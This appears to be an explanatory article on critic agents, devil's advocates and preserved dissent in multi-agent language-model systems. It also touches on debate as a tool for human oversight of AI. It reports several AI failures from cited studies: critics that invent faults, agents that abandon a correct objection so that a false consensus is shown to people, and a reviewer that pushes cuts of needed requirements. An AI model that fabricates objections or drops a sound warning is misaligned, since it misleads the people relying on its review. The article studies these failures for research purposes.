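# Adversarial critique and preserved dissent in multi-agent AI systems

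## What critic agents and preserved dissent are

In adversarial critique, one AI system looks for faults in another's output. Preserved dissent means keeping a minority's answer, and the reasons for it, when several AI systems disagree on a question. Both belong to the study of multi-agent systems, in which several language models (programs that produce text in reply to text, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude) work on one task to produce a combined result.

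An *agent* is a language model with a role, instructions and sometimes tools, such as a search engine. The agent that writes the draft, answer or recommendation is the *proposer*. A *critic* is an agent whose task is to find faults in another agent's output, though it may find none. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), the critic reads the proposer's solution and can agree or disagree with it. A *devil's advocate* must argue against the position, whatever its own answer would be. *Dissent* is any answer or objection that differs from the one most agents in the group state, and an agent can dissent without being told to.

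A multi-agent system that produces several answers has to combine them into one. It can use a *majority vote*, which picks the answer that most agents give, or *synthesis*, in which one model reads all the answers and writes a single merged text.

In an invented example, a company asks three agents whether to move its customer records to a new database this weekend. Two approve because the new system has passed its tests and the schedule looks sound. The third objects that nobody has ever tested restoring the backup, so the company doesn't know whether it could recover its records if the move went wrong. A majority vote would approve the move and leave no record of the objection. A synthesis of the three answers could do better by requiring a restore test before the move. But it could also produce something like "proceed, with the usual backup precautions", which seems to address the objection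 but doesn't, because the third agent's concern is that those precautions may not work.

### Where opposition can enter

Opposition to the migration can enter before there is an answer, while the agents discuss it, or after they have finished.

Before a multi-agent system settles on an answer, disagreement comes from a critic agent. For example, a proposer agent drafts a plan that ends with "if the migration fails, restore from backup". The critic asks whether anybody has tried that, and the proposer adds a restore test to Friday's schedule. This improves the plan without a vote, provided that the critic found the real fault and the proposer didn't dismiss it.

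During discussion, the objection comes from a dissenting peer. The three agents read one another's answers and revise their own. The objector may persuade the others, or it may drop the point because the other two seem unconcerned. In *Multi-LLM Debate*, Estornell and Liu (2024) give a mathematical reason to worry about the second outcome. In their model, each answer an agent reads shifts what it is likely to write next, so many similar answers outweigh a single different one, and a group of similar models tends to settle on the majority's initial view. Their proofs concern what happens as the number of similar agents or answers grows without limit, so they show a tendency towards the majority but don't predict what any particular group of three will do.

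What happens to an objection after discussion depends on the aggregation rule and the written report. The migration would have been stopped by a rule that required unanimous approval, or by one that let a single agent block any step the company can't undo. A report can recommend going ahead and still include the objection and its reason below the recommendation, for the person who has to sign. *Preserved dissent* covers both the rule that gives a minority view some weight and the record that keeps it. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) similarly recommends that when a minority answer points to a potentially serious risk, the warning should stay visible even if the system presents one reconciled answer.

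### Why a majority can fail

There is a good case for voting, based on the jury theorem that the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives the modern version, in which voters choose between two options, one of them correct. If each voter has the same chance of being right, better than one half, and their errors are independent, meaning that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward certainty as the group grows.

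Suppose each of the three agents is right 70% of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.343. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.441, with the factor of 3 because any one of the three can be the one that is wrong. The majority is therefore right 78.4% of the time, against 70% for an agent alone. With five such agents the majority is right 83.7% of the time, and with fifteen about 95%.

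All of that gain comes from errors falling on different questions. The majority goes wrong only when at least two agents go wrong at once, and independent agents don't do that very often. If the three always err together, the second and third votes add nothing:

| Outcome for three agents, each right 70% of the time | Independent errors | Errors always together |
|---|---|---|
| All three right | 34.3% | 70% |
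| Two right, one wrong | 44.1% | 0% |
| One right, two wrong | 18.9% | 0% |
| All three wrong | 2.7% | 30% |
| **Majority right** | **78.4%** | **70%** |

Different agents or models tend to be wrong on the same questions, which is called having *correlated errors*. Correlation raises the chance that all three are wrong from about one in 37 to nearly one in three (see the "all three wrong" row). This matters because a panel that is unanimous and wrong looks the same from outside as one that is unanimous and right.

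Agents that never see each other's answers aren't necessarily independent. Voters who never communicate can still share evidence, concepts and methods, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, and a shared source that misleads one of them will tend to mislead the rest. The three agents in the example have all read the same project documents, so if those documents describe the backup as sound, all three start from the same unsupported premise. Language models also learn from much of the same text, so a misconception that one picks up in training is likely to turn up in others, and Estornell and Liu doubt that adding more models would help. On one leaderboard that Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) analysed in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, two models that both missed a question chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with one third by chance.

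Real panels sit somewhere between the two columns of the table. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, model the middle ground by splitting each agent's judgement into a component that all agents share and a component of its own. Adding agents averages out the individual components and does nothing to the shared one, so some error always remains. For agents with accuracy p and correlation ρ between their judgements, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

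Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the function that turns a distance from the average into a probability. Put in p = 0.7 and ρ = 0.6, which is close to the average that Li and Hai estimated between openly available models from different families, and the result is about 25%. An endless committee of such agents would be right 75% of the time, which is worse than three independent ones. The formula assumes identical agents and a particular bell-shaped form of dependence, so the exact figure shouldn't carry much weight.

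Whether a vote helps in practice depends on how much the voters' errors overlap. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%, although at least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions. Models that missed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The paper attributes the shortfall to correlated errors, which are surely part of the cause, but a vote also gives weak models the same weight as strong ones. The 98.4% figure probably also includes some lucky guesses, since 15 models were answering multiple-choice questions. In *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), three classifiers label speakers at city council meetings, using the same underlying model but different examples and context. Their errors overlapped heavily, but 24–30% of each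 classifier's mistakes were unique to it, which was enough for the majority vote to reach 87.7%, above any of the three.

Condorcet's other condition, that each agent is more likely to be right than wrong, can also fail. If each agent is right only 40% of the time on a question, a majority of three independent agents is right 35.2% of the time, and adding more agents lowers that further. This can happen even when agents have a good average score, because nearly all of them may go wrong on a certain class of misleading questions.

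Then there is the matter of what a split vote is worth. The 78.4% is an average over all the votes that the panel might produce, and the company in the example has one particular vote in front of it. For independent agents of equal accuracy p, with q = 1 − p, a majority that leads by d votes is right with probability

1 / (1 + (q/p)^d).

If three independent agents are each right 70% of the time, a unanimous vote is right 92.7% of the time. A two-to-one majority is right 70% of the time, because the objector cancels out one of the approvals and leaves the company with the evidence of one agent. Disagreement alone doesn't show that the panel has malfunctioned, since three such agents disagree 63% of the time. Sasahara and colleagues calculate that among twenty advisers who are each right 90% of the time, at least two will be on each side in about 61% of votes, yet the majority is almost never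 wrong.

A 30% chance of error may be tolerable when choosing a file name, but for the migration it depends on the stakes. If the plan was equally likely to be safe or unsafe before the vote, going ahead is the worse choice once losing the records would be more than about 2.3 times as bad as a delay (0.7 divided by 0.3). The company can therefore be unwise to act on a majority verdict even when that verdict is probably right. Li and Hai prove more generally that as a wrongful approval becomes more harmful, the best rule never requires fewer approvals and may require more.

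This arithmetic leaves out the third agent's reason. A vote reduces each answer to a yes or a no, but the useful part of this dissent is a claim that somebody can check with one phone call to the operations team. If nobody has restored the backup, the number of approvals hardly matters. The count is also two to one whether the approvers never considered the backup or considered it and thought the risk worth taking. The jury theorem doesn't fully cover the second case, because it applies only to questions that have a correct answer, and how much risk a company should accept depends partly on what it values.

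### Two procedures called debate

The word "debate" in this literature names two procedures with different purposes.

One procedure is *multi-agent discussion*, which many papers call multi-agent debate. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) gave it the form that later work adopted. Several copies of a language model answer a question separately, then read one another's answers and revise their own over a few rounds. Most of the experiments used three copies of the model then behind ChatGPT and two rounds, and the paper reported better results on arithmetic and school mathematics than a plain majority vote. It also reported that the copies were rather agreeable and usually converged on one answer, which they confidently affirmed even when it was wrong. The characteristic risk of this procedure is *false consensus*,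 which is agreement that the evidence doesn't support.

The other is *oversight debate*, which is five years older. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), a paper from OpenAI, proposed it as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work they could not check themselves. Two agents argue before a human judge, who picks the winner, and one agent's gain is the other's loss. In the paper's example, the question is where to go on holiday. One agent answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to follow one line of argument to a point that a person can settle, rather than compare every destination in the world.

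In the migration case, multi-agent discussion would have the three agents read each other's assessments, revise them and vote. Oversight debate would have one agent argue for the move and another against it, before an engineer who must sign off and knows less about the database than either agent. Adopting the other agents' view is part of an agent's role in a discussion, but an agent that abandons its own answer in an oversight debate loses. Elasky and colleagues make the same distinction between debate before a judge and round-robin debate that ends in a vote. Evidence about one set-up doesn't transfer easily to the other. For example, an improvement in school arithmetic after three copies of a model have discussed their answers is very little evidence about whether a weaker judge can catch a stronger system's mistake.

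## Critic agents that review a draft

A critic agent works in a loop with the proposer. The proposer writes a draft, the critic lists the problems it sees, and the proposer replies by accepting or rejecting each point. The proposer then revises the draft, and a stopping rule determines whether it goes back to the critic.

In the migration case, the critic objects that the backup is untested and that the plan names no one to call if something breaks overnight. The proposer adds a restore test but rejects the second objection, because the on-call list is in an appendix that the critic overlooked. The critic reads the new draft, finds no other problems, and the loop ends.

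The critic can miss a fault or report one that isn't there. The proposer can dismiss a good objection or give in to a bad one, and a revision that fixes one part of the draft, such as the backup, can break another, such as the schedule. A loop that ends only when the critic has no more complaints will never end if the critic always finds one, so most systems also cap the number of rounds. *CyberCorrect* (2026) goes further by stopping when the estimated error no longer falls or when drafts start to swing back and forth, and it keeps old versions so that it can return to a better one. With these safeguards, 8.2% of corrections made the output worse, compared with 22.7% with plain retrying.

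### When a critique pays

Whether the loop is worth running comes down to bookkeeping. Let p be the share of drafts that are right before the critique, f the share of wrong drafts that the loop repairs, and b the share of right drafts that it damages. The loop gains (1 − p)f and loses pb, so the final accuracy is

p + (1 − p)f − pb.

In a hypothetical example, the proposer is right 77% of the time and the loop corrects half of the wrong drafts. If the loop also makes 2% of the right drafts wrong, accuracy rises to 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.5 − 0.77 × 0.02 = 0.87. If it makes 16% of them wrong, accuracy falls slightly, to 0.76, even though the loop still corrects half of the wrong drafts.

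Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) derived the same relation in *Confidence v.s. Critique* for models that correct their own answers. Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption* that the relation is an identity, not a theory. It holds exactly on any set of tasks scored before and after by the same rule. It becomes a prediction only when someone applies the rates to new tasks, where the rates may differ.

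The loop pays when

f > b × p / (1 − p).

The multiplier p/(1 − p) is 3 when the proposer is right 75% of the time and 19 when it is right 95% of the time. So a more accurate proposer needs a critic that damages a much smaller share of correct drafts. At 95%, a loop that damages more than one in 19 correct drafts lowers accuracy even if it repairs every wrong one.

Yang and colleagues measured both rates by asking models each question a second time. These are four of their results on school mathematics, with the break-even rate worked out from the formula:

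| Model | Right before | Damage rate b | Repair rate f | f needed to break even | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 20% | 78.1% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 4.4% | 33.8% | 19% | 84.0% |
| GLM4 9B | 64.9% | 12.1% | 19.0% | 22% | 63.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 47% | 92.1% |

GPT-4 Turbo changed the smallest share of its right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell. It had more right answers to lose, and it corrected only about half as many wrong answers as it needed to make up for the losses.

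Reitich does the same count for a result from Huang and colleagues (2024), in which GPT-4 fell from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after correcting itself. Only nine answers were wrong at first, so the model must have changed at least eight right answers to wrong ones, and possibly as many as 17. It reached 195 when Huang and colleagues let it revise only the answers already known to be wrong, but outside an experiment nobody knows in advance which those are.

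Yang and colleagues told Llama 3 8B to look harder for errors. Across three tests, the average repair rate rose from 29.3% to 48.7%, but the damage rate also rose, from 9.1% to 32.2%. On the mathematics test, the rates under this critical prompt imply a final accuracy of about 69%, below the model's initial 71%. A prompt that stressed confidence lowered both rates. Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *MALLM*, report a slightly more encouraging result from agents in a discussion. Agents told to look for weaknesses and question assumptions scored 61.4% on yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer, against 58.6% for neutral agents. This difference could easily be noise, because the standard deviations over three runs were 3.3 and 1.6 points.

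Repeated rounds of review have limited benefit. If f and b stay constant, accuracy approaches f/(f + b), whatever its starting point. With the invented rates above, that limit is 96% when the loop damages 2% of right drafts and 76% when it damages 16%. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) assumes constant rates and reports supporting experiments. In many settings, f seems more likely to fall, because the loop fixes the easy errors first and leaves the hard ones. *Self-Correcting Large Language Models* (2025) found no consistent gain from repeated rounds on either open-ended or multiple-choice questions.

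### The proposer as its own critic

In the simplest arrangement, which Madaan and colleagues named Self-Refine in 2023, one model writes a draft, criticises it and revises it. Later results are mixed. In tests reported in *CyberCorrect*, Self-Refine scored 70.3, compared with 58.4 for no correction. But in *Adversarial Review*, Qiu and Gill (2026) found that the model solved 77% of programming problems both with and without self-critique.

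Qiu and Gill say this happens because the writer and the critic are the same model and make the same mistakes, which is another case of correlated errors.

*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) offers another reason why self-critique can help strong models less. Calculation slips, which a model can catch by redoing the sum, made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. More of the DeepSeek model's errors lay in how it had set up the problem. Its self-correction rate stayed at 20% after the first round, while GPT-3.5's rose to 68% by the third. The paper calls this explanation a hypothesis, and a comparison of a few models can't establish much more.

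Advice from a much weaker agent can be worse than none if the proposer can't tell when to ignore it. Reitich had one model read another's worked solution to an arithmetic problem and then solve the problem again, which is cruder than a critique but poses the same problem of deciding which model is right. Llama 3.2 alone answered 83.8% of the 500 problems correctly. After reading solutions from the weaker Mistral, it corrected 32 of its 81 wrong answers but got 114 of its 419 right answers wrong, and its accuracy fell to 67.4%. When Mistral read Llama's solutions, its accuracy rose from 34.6% to 85.2%.

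### Adversarial Review

Qiu and Gill propose having a critic check the review before anyone acts on it. Their system, Adversarial Review, has three agents: a proposer that writes code, a reviewer that looks for bugs in it, and a critic that checks whether every bug on the reviewer's list is real and whether the reviewer missed any.

The code stays frozen while the reviewer and the critic argue, so that the proposer doesn't rewrite working code over a complaint that is about to be dropped. The reviewer writes a review, the critic agrees or disagrees, and the reviewer responds with a new version, for up to five rounds. The proposer then edits the code, and the process starts again on the new draft. It ends when the reviewer finds no flaws at the first attempt and the critic immediately agrees.

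All three roles ran on the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, in separate calls, so the agents differed in their instructions and context but not in their training.

Qiu and Gill developed this design by first testing simpler ones on 105 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that runs each program against hidden tests. "Zero-shot" means the model writes the program once, without review.

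| Method | Agents | All 105 tasks | 57 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| Self-Refine | 1 | 77% | 35 |
| One reviewer | 2 | 77% | 36 |
| Two reviewers | 3 | 75% | 34 |
| MARS | 5 | 82% | 39 |
| Adversarial Review | 3 | 87% | 43 |

MARS (Multi-Agent Review System) is an earlier design with one author, three reviewers who don't see one another's work, and a meta-reviewer. Each reviewer accepts or rejects the draft, gives a confidence score and justifies the decision. The meta-reviewer is instructed to weigh the reasons rather than count votes, and if it rejects the draft, it sends the author one set of suggestions. The text of Qiu and Gill's paper reports 85% and 43 hard tasks for MARS, but their table has different figures. This report uses the table's figures because only they are consistent with the differences stated later in the text (five points over the simpler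 methods and three hard tasks over the single reviewer).

Adversarial Review solved 91 of the 105 tasks and MARS solved 86, a lead of about five percentage points that could be due to chance. If each method had been tested on its own random sample of 105 tasks, the standard error of the difference would be about five points, and the 95% interval would run from roughly −5 to +15. Because both methods faced the same tasks, a more sensitive test is possible, using only the tasks that one method solved and the other failed. In the most favourable case for Adversarial Review, it solved five tasks that MARS failed, and MARS solved none that it failed. If each of those five tasks were equally likely to favour either method, all five would favour the same method 6.25% of the time, so even then the lead would not be significant at the usual 5% threshold.

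The lead over zero-shot is ten tasks and is better supported. It would pass the threshold if zero-shot solved no more than five tasks that Adversarial Review failed, which is plausible, but the published totals don't show whether it's true. They also don't show the repair and damage rates. A loop that starts at 77% reaches 87% if it repairs half of the wrong drafts and damages 2% of the right ones, but also if it repairs three quarters of the wrong drafts and damages about 9% of the right ones.

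The comparison may also be a little unfair to MARS. In the original *MARS* (2025), to keep b low, the author agent is instructed to revise only when it strongly agrees with the meta-reviewer and otherwise to insist on its first answer. In their version on LiveCodeBench, Qiu and Gill told the author agent to rewrite the program to address the review, without mentioning that it could refuse.

#### When the reviewer and the critic agree too easily

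Qiu and Gill then tested the reviews without any editing on SWE-PRBench, a benchmark of 100 real pull requests, which are changes to a program submitted for approval. A separate model, GPT-5.2, compared each agent's comments with the human reviewer's. The score, F1, combines the share of the agent's comments that match the human's with the share of the human's comments that the agent found. A perfect score is 1.

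Adversarial Review scored lowest at 0.457, behind a single reviewer (0.495), MARS (0.501) and two independent reviewers (0.503). Qiu and Gill describe two cases that went wrong in different ways.

In one case, the reviewer found a real bug and added two or three vague worries. The critic's job was partly to shorten the list, but it agreed with every comment and added another speculative bug. The judge marked three of the five resulting comments as fabricated.

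In the other, the reviewer approved the change and the critic raised a concern that Qiu and Gill later confirmed by hand. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic conceded, and the final review omitted the bug. The procedure had discarded a correct dissent, and a person reading the result would have seen two agents in agreement. MARS caught the bug, perhaps because no agent in MARS can argue a reviewer out of an objection.

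Their remedy was to change the prompts and nothing else. The critic had been choosing between agreeing and disagreeing, and now it must choose one of three verdicts:

- it agrees, and the reviewer keeps every point unchanged;
- it disagrees and cites code that contradicts a point, and the reviewer revises or drops that point;
- it has a concern but no contradicting code, and the reviewer must then cite code that either confirms the bug or refutes it.

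Under its prompt, the reviewer must also include any missed bug that the critic reports. In the migration case, "the maintenance log shows no restore since March" would be a disagreement with evidence, while "I doubt that anybody has tested this" would be a concern that the reviewer would have to check against the log before keeping or dropping it.

With these prompts the score rose to 0.533, the highest of the five. The rule addresses the lost objection quite directly, since a confident reply is no longer enough to dismiss an objection. It less obviously addresses the padded list. If the critic agrees with many weak complaints, the reviewer must keep them all under the new rule.

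Qiu and Gill found the failures on this benchmark, rewrote the prompts in response, and scored the new version on all 100 pull requests in the benchmark. They report no held-out set, so some of the gain could come from fitting the prompts to these cases. The fitting is probably modest, because they made only one revision and its wording is general. Still, the final lead over two independent reviewers is 0.030, reported without a margin of error, and the judge can mark a valid comment as wrong because the human reviewer didn't make it.

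#### Repairs to real software

The last test used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems reported in open-source projects that an agent has to fix. Adversarial Review fixed 75.2%, MARS 72.6% and zero-shot 71.6%. The test used the older version of Adversarial Review, which has two verdicts, so the result is not evidence about the new rule. That version used about 4.5 times as many tokens (the units of text a model reads and writes) as zero-shot.

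The gain over zero-shot is 18 problems out of 500. By the same sort of paired test, that would be statistically significant if the two methods had different outcomes on fewer than about 75 problems. Some of the advantage may come from planning, because Adversarial Review made the agent write a plan, with the root cause and the alternatives it had considered, and submit it for review before changing the code. The instructions for zero-shot and MARS contained no such step, so the experiment can't separate the effect of planning from that of the critic.

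Two of the repairs show how the loop can help and hurt. In the plotting library matplotlib, clearing a chart wiped settings it should have kept. Zero-shot and MARS both tried to restore the settings after the reset had destroyed them, and both failed the hidden tests. The reviewer in Adversarial Review made the same mistake, but the critic caught it, and the proposer changed the reset itself with a shorter patch that passed.

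The task was to add one option to a table-writing function in the astronomy library astropy. During planning, the reviewer asked what would happen if a user called the reading function separately. The critic could have objected that nobody had asked for that, but it did not. The proposer added a new reading function and removed a setting that other code relied on. Its patch failed the tests that the plain zero-shot patch had passed.

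### Who grades the revised document

Most recommendations can't be tested the way programs can, so a person or a model has to judge whether a revised document is better. The evidence for these cases is limited.

In *TriAdReview* (Zhou, Dai and Ling, 2026), a DeepSeek model wrote technical documents and two other models criticized them. One acted as an engineering devil's advocate, and the other as a "proposal destroyer" that looked for crashes and data loss. The DeepSeek model could reject their suggestions, and a model then ruled on each dispute. Over five tasks with five runs each, the average score rose from 23.8 to 26.2 out of 50, at seven times the cost.

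But the same DeepSeek model that had written the documents also graded them to produce those numbers. The second grader, which was one of the two reviewers, gave 30.2 against 29.4, a difference that wasn't significant. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the truth lies somewhere between the two results, but this is less reassuring because neither grader was independent.

By the first grader's scores, security audits improved by 27.6%, code by 20.8% and architecture designs by 15.6%, but requirements analysis got 7.5% worse. A requirements document has to cover everything the client asked for, and the devil's advocate kept proposing cuts, including a module the client needed. The completeness score fell from 4.4 to 2.8 out of 10. Zhou and colleagues conclude that adversarial review suits drafts with too much in them and harms drafts that need to be complete. This is a sensible reading and fits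 the formula, since a critic rewarded for cutting will damage a document whose parts all belong there. However, it is based on one task and five runs per configuration, and changing the reviewer's prompt to look for missing requirements only partly helped.

Two details of the design may have contributed. The reviewers saw only the first 3,000 characters of each document, perhaps 500 words, so they judged long proposals by their openings. The dispute rules also had the DeepSeek model judge one reviewer's rejected suggestions, although it was the writer that had rejected them. The paper presents its judging scheme as a safeguard against self-adjudication, but the scheme doesn't prevent it for that reviewer's suggestions. Across 212 disputes, the writer won 58%, the reviewer won 15%, and the rest ended in compromise.

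In *Enhancing Multi-Agent LLM Output Quality Through Adversarial Critique*, Kalra and Gupta tested a simpler loop called AdversarialMAS, in which one agent writes, another criticises and a third revises. On 15 prompts covering business strategy, research proposals and software design, it scored 4.19 out of 5, against 4.13 for Self-Refine and 4.00 for a single agent. Its lead over Self-Refine amounts to less than one point in total across the 15 outputs, and Self-Refine scored higher on software design. A language model that the paper doesn't name did the scoring, and it gave the single agent exactly 4.00 in all three subjects, which suggests that it barely distinguished between outputs. Llama 3.1 8B played every role, so the "independent" critic was the same model with a different prompt.

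### Critics that invent faults

The damage rate b depends on how often the critic objects to a correct draft and how often the resulting revision makes it incorrect. The evidence on the first rate is now fairly good, and nearly all of it comes from computer code, where a test can show that the draft was correct.

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models a task description and a Python program, and asked whether the program met the description. On one standard set of problems, GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes or no, and 73.2% when it also had to explain any rejection and supply a corrected program. The longer prompt raised the rejection rate from 26.2% to 36.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 25.6% to 34.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. It also reduced the number of buggy programs that got through, but few had got through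 with the shorter prompt.

Take the earlier example, in which the proposer is right 77% of the time and the loop repairs half of its wrong drafts. The loop breaks even at b = 0.149. Suppose that one in five needless revisions breaks a working program, which is an invented figure. A critic that objects to 26% of correct drafts then gives b = 0.05, and the loop is well worth running. The other critic, whose prompt differs by only a few lines, objects to 73% and gives b = 0.146, which removes almost all of the benefit.

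Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 reasons that the models gave for rejecting correct programs. Almost half were broad claims that the logic was wrong, often without a checkable example. Another 14% cited requirements that weren't in the description. Complaints about style or speed were rare, so most of the false objections look serious, and a proposer can't filter them out by ignoring trivial comments.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) also found that critics rejected correct work more often than they missed errors, this time in code for designing computer chips. Twelve models each judged 114 correct modules and 114 buggy ones. Together they rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. Claude Haiku 5.5 wrongly rejected about 2% of correct modules, while GPT-4.1 rejected 59%, so the choice of critic can matter more than the design of the loop.

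Asking the same model several times didn't help, because it gave the same verdict all five times on more than 90% of modules. Making weaker models reason before giving a verdict did help, and GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 70% to 86%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning but leaving the verdict first made the answers longer and no better. Jin and Chen's prompts also put the verdict before the explanation, so their result may be compatible with this one. Asking for reasons seems to help when they come early enough to change the verdict, whereas asking for them after the verdict may just imply that a fault is expected.

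A critic can also correctly reject a draft for the wrong reason. Mahmud checked the explanations and found that 94% of the correct detections named the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B flagged 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained the defect in only 41% of all buggy modules. A proposer that acted on the incorrect explanations would be fixing the wrong thing.

Running the code is a stronger check than asking another agent, provided that the test itself is sound. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that more than 80 agents, including some assigned to attack the claim, unanimously and wrongly agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular security hole, which a single empirical test ruled out. *ExeCRE* (2026), however, describes a self-correction system that flagged a correct solution as faulty because it had generated its tests from an unreliable reference program.

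### Training a critic

Prompts that lead a model to fix more wrong answers mostly also lead it to spoil more right ones, but training might help with both. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models on questions paired with an initial answer, sometimes right and sometimes wrong, so that they learned to keep the right answers and fix the others. These models did both more often than models given ordinary fine-tuning.

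Deciding what to reward is hard when training a separate critic. Rewarding it when the proposer's second answer is better than its first is unreliable, because an answer can improve for reasons unrelated to the critique, and a good critique can fail because the proposer revises badly. *Critique-RL* (2025) tried several versions of this reward and found them insufficient. It traced the failures by examining how well the critic could tell right answers from wrong ones.

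*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) therefore rewards the critic only if the weakness is real, the proposer acts on the comment, and the revision improves on that point. The method trains the critic for one proposer and updates the two in turn, because advice that suits a weak writer may be useless to a better one. *No More Stale Feedback* (2026) also lets the critic change along with the agent it advises. Its prompt allows at most one or two suggestions, based strictly on the official score for the task, which leaves less room for the speculative padding that Qiu and Gill saw. The prompt also forbids praise, so the critic must always find something to improve, which suits an agent in training better than a finished plan that may already be right.

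Training can also target how the proposer responds to criticism. *ReCrit* (2026) rewards a model according to how its answer changes under criticism, distinguishing useful corrections from changes that make a right answer wrong. For Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, average accuracy after criticism rose from 38.15% to 51.49% across three benchmarks. The other training methods reached at most 41.71%, including one that also learned from critiques but didn't separate good changes from bad ones.

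People who work with critics may supply some of the same judgement. According to *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), McAleese and colleagues (2024) found that their trained critics caught more bugs than unaided people but also invented some, and that a person and a critic together invented fewer than the critic alone.

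## Devil's advocates and panels of different models

A devil's advocate has to object to a draft, whereas a critic may find nothing wrong with it. A panel can also get opposition from agents that run on different models, which may disagree because they learned different things. Long before language models existed, psychologists tested on people whether instructed disagreement can replace real disagreement, an old question about committees.

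### Sincere and assigned dissent among people

In 1998 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth began an experiment that kept a dissenter's arguments the same and changed only what the others knew about the dissenter. As Nemeth recounts in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018), groups of four sat behind partitions and discussed by computer how much compensation to award in an injury case. Everyone initially favoured less than $150,000. Each participant received scripted messages, in which one colleague sometimes argued for a much larger sum. Some participants took this for the colleague's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked the colleague to play devil's advocate.

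Afterwards the participants wrote down their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter had more thoughts of their own and weighed both sides. Those who had faced a devil's advocate found more reasons for the view they already held, roughly the opposite of the technique's purpose.

*Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) tested whether devil's advocates are less effective than sincere dissenters only because nobody knows what the advocates really believe. Participants discussed a management problem over eight rounds with either a sincere dissenter or one of three devil's advocates: one whose real opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned argument, and one known to believe it. Those who faced the sincere dissenter came up with more and better solutions, and the kind of devil's advocate the others faced made no difference.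 Assigning the argument removed the benefit of dissent even when the advocate believed it.

These experiments measured thoughts and ideas, not whether anybody reached a correct decision. The 2001 experiment also compared devil's advocates with a sincere dissenter, whereas much of the business research makes the easier comparison with having no opponent. In *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses*, for example, participants recommended a strategy for a company with the help of an expert's proposal, a devil's advocate or dialectical inquiry, in which the opponent also offers a rival plan. Charles Schwenk pooled experiments of this kind in a 1990 meta-analysis. Valacich and Schwenk, in *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects*, later summarised the literature as showing that both techniques improve on expert advice without conflict, though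 a devil's advocate could still be less effective than a sincere dissenter.

In 2002, Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey varied both real disagreement and the use of a devil's advocate in a study of 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Groups that really disagreed were less prone to search only for supporting information than groups that used a devil's advocate. Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey found that groups with both a real difference of opinion and a devil's advocate were less inclined to persist with a losing investment. A devil's advocate may therefore work better as an addition to an existing disagreement than as a replacement for one.

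Real dissent can also do harm. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, a meta-analysis of 78 articles, found that disagreement among top managers over strategy harms their organisations, partly by damaging relationships and partly by disrupting how they make decisions. AI agents have no working relationships to damage, but dissent could still disrupt how they make decisions.

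### Fixed, triggered and fading opposition

The bluntest way to assign opposition is to have one agent always disagree with the others. *RedDebate* (2025), which uses discussion to make models' answers safer, includes a "devil" agent that is prompted to reject other agents' answers whether or not they are correct, and to raise even minor or speculative flaws. In *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence*, Chang and Chang (2025) cite a 2024 system by Liang and colleagues as an example of fixed opposition, in which adversarial roles keep the same intensity throughout.

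Nemeth's finding may not carry over directly to AI agents, because it depended on people knowing that the dissenter was playing a role. An agent that reads another agent's text doesn't know this unless its prompt reveals it. A simpler problem is that other agents learn nothing from the mere fact that an agent objects if it always does. Its vote therefore shouldn't cancel one of the two approvals in the migration example, as the third agent's sincere objection did. Only a devil's advocate's argument, such as the claim that nobody has tested the backup, can give the company a reason to wait.

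#### The catfish agent

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Silence is Not Consensus*, add an opposing agent when a team of medical agents agrees too easily. They call it a catfish agent, after the story that a catfish in a tank keeps the sardines moving. A moderator first grades the case by difficulty. In a basic case, the catfish agent only comments on the moderator's diagnosis. In an intermediate case, it joins the team as a specialist and watches for weak reasoning. In the hardest cases, it moves between several teams and chooses its own medical persona.

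The catfish agent adjusts its tone to how firmly the team agrees. It asks gentle questions when the agents converge on thin evidence, and challenges them openly when they agree quickly and without criticism. The discussion stops after two interventions in a row produce no real difference, or when it reaches a round limit.

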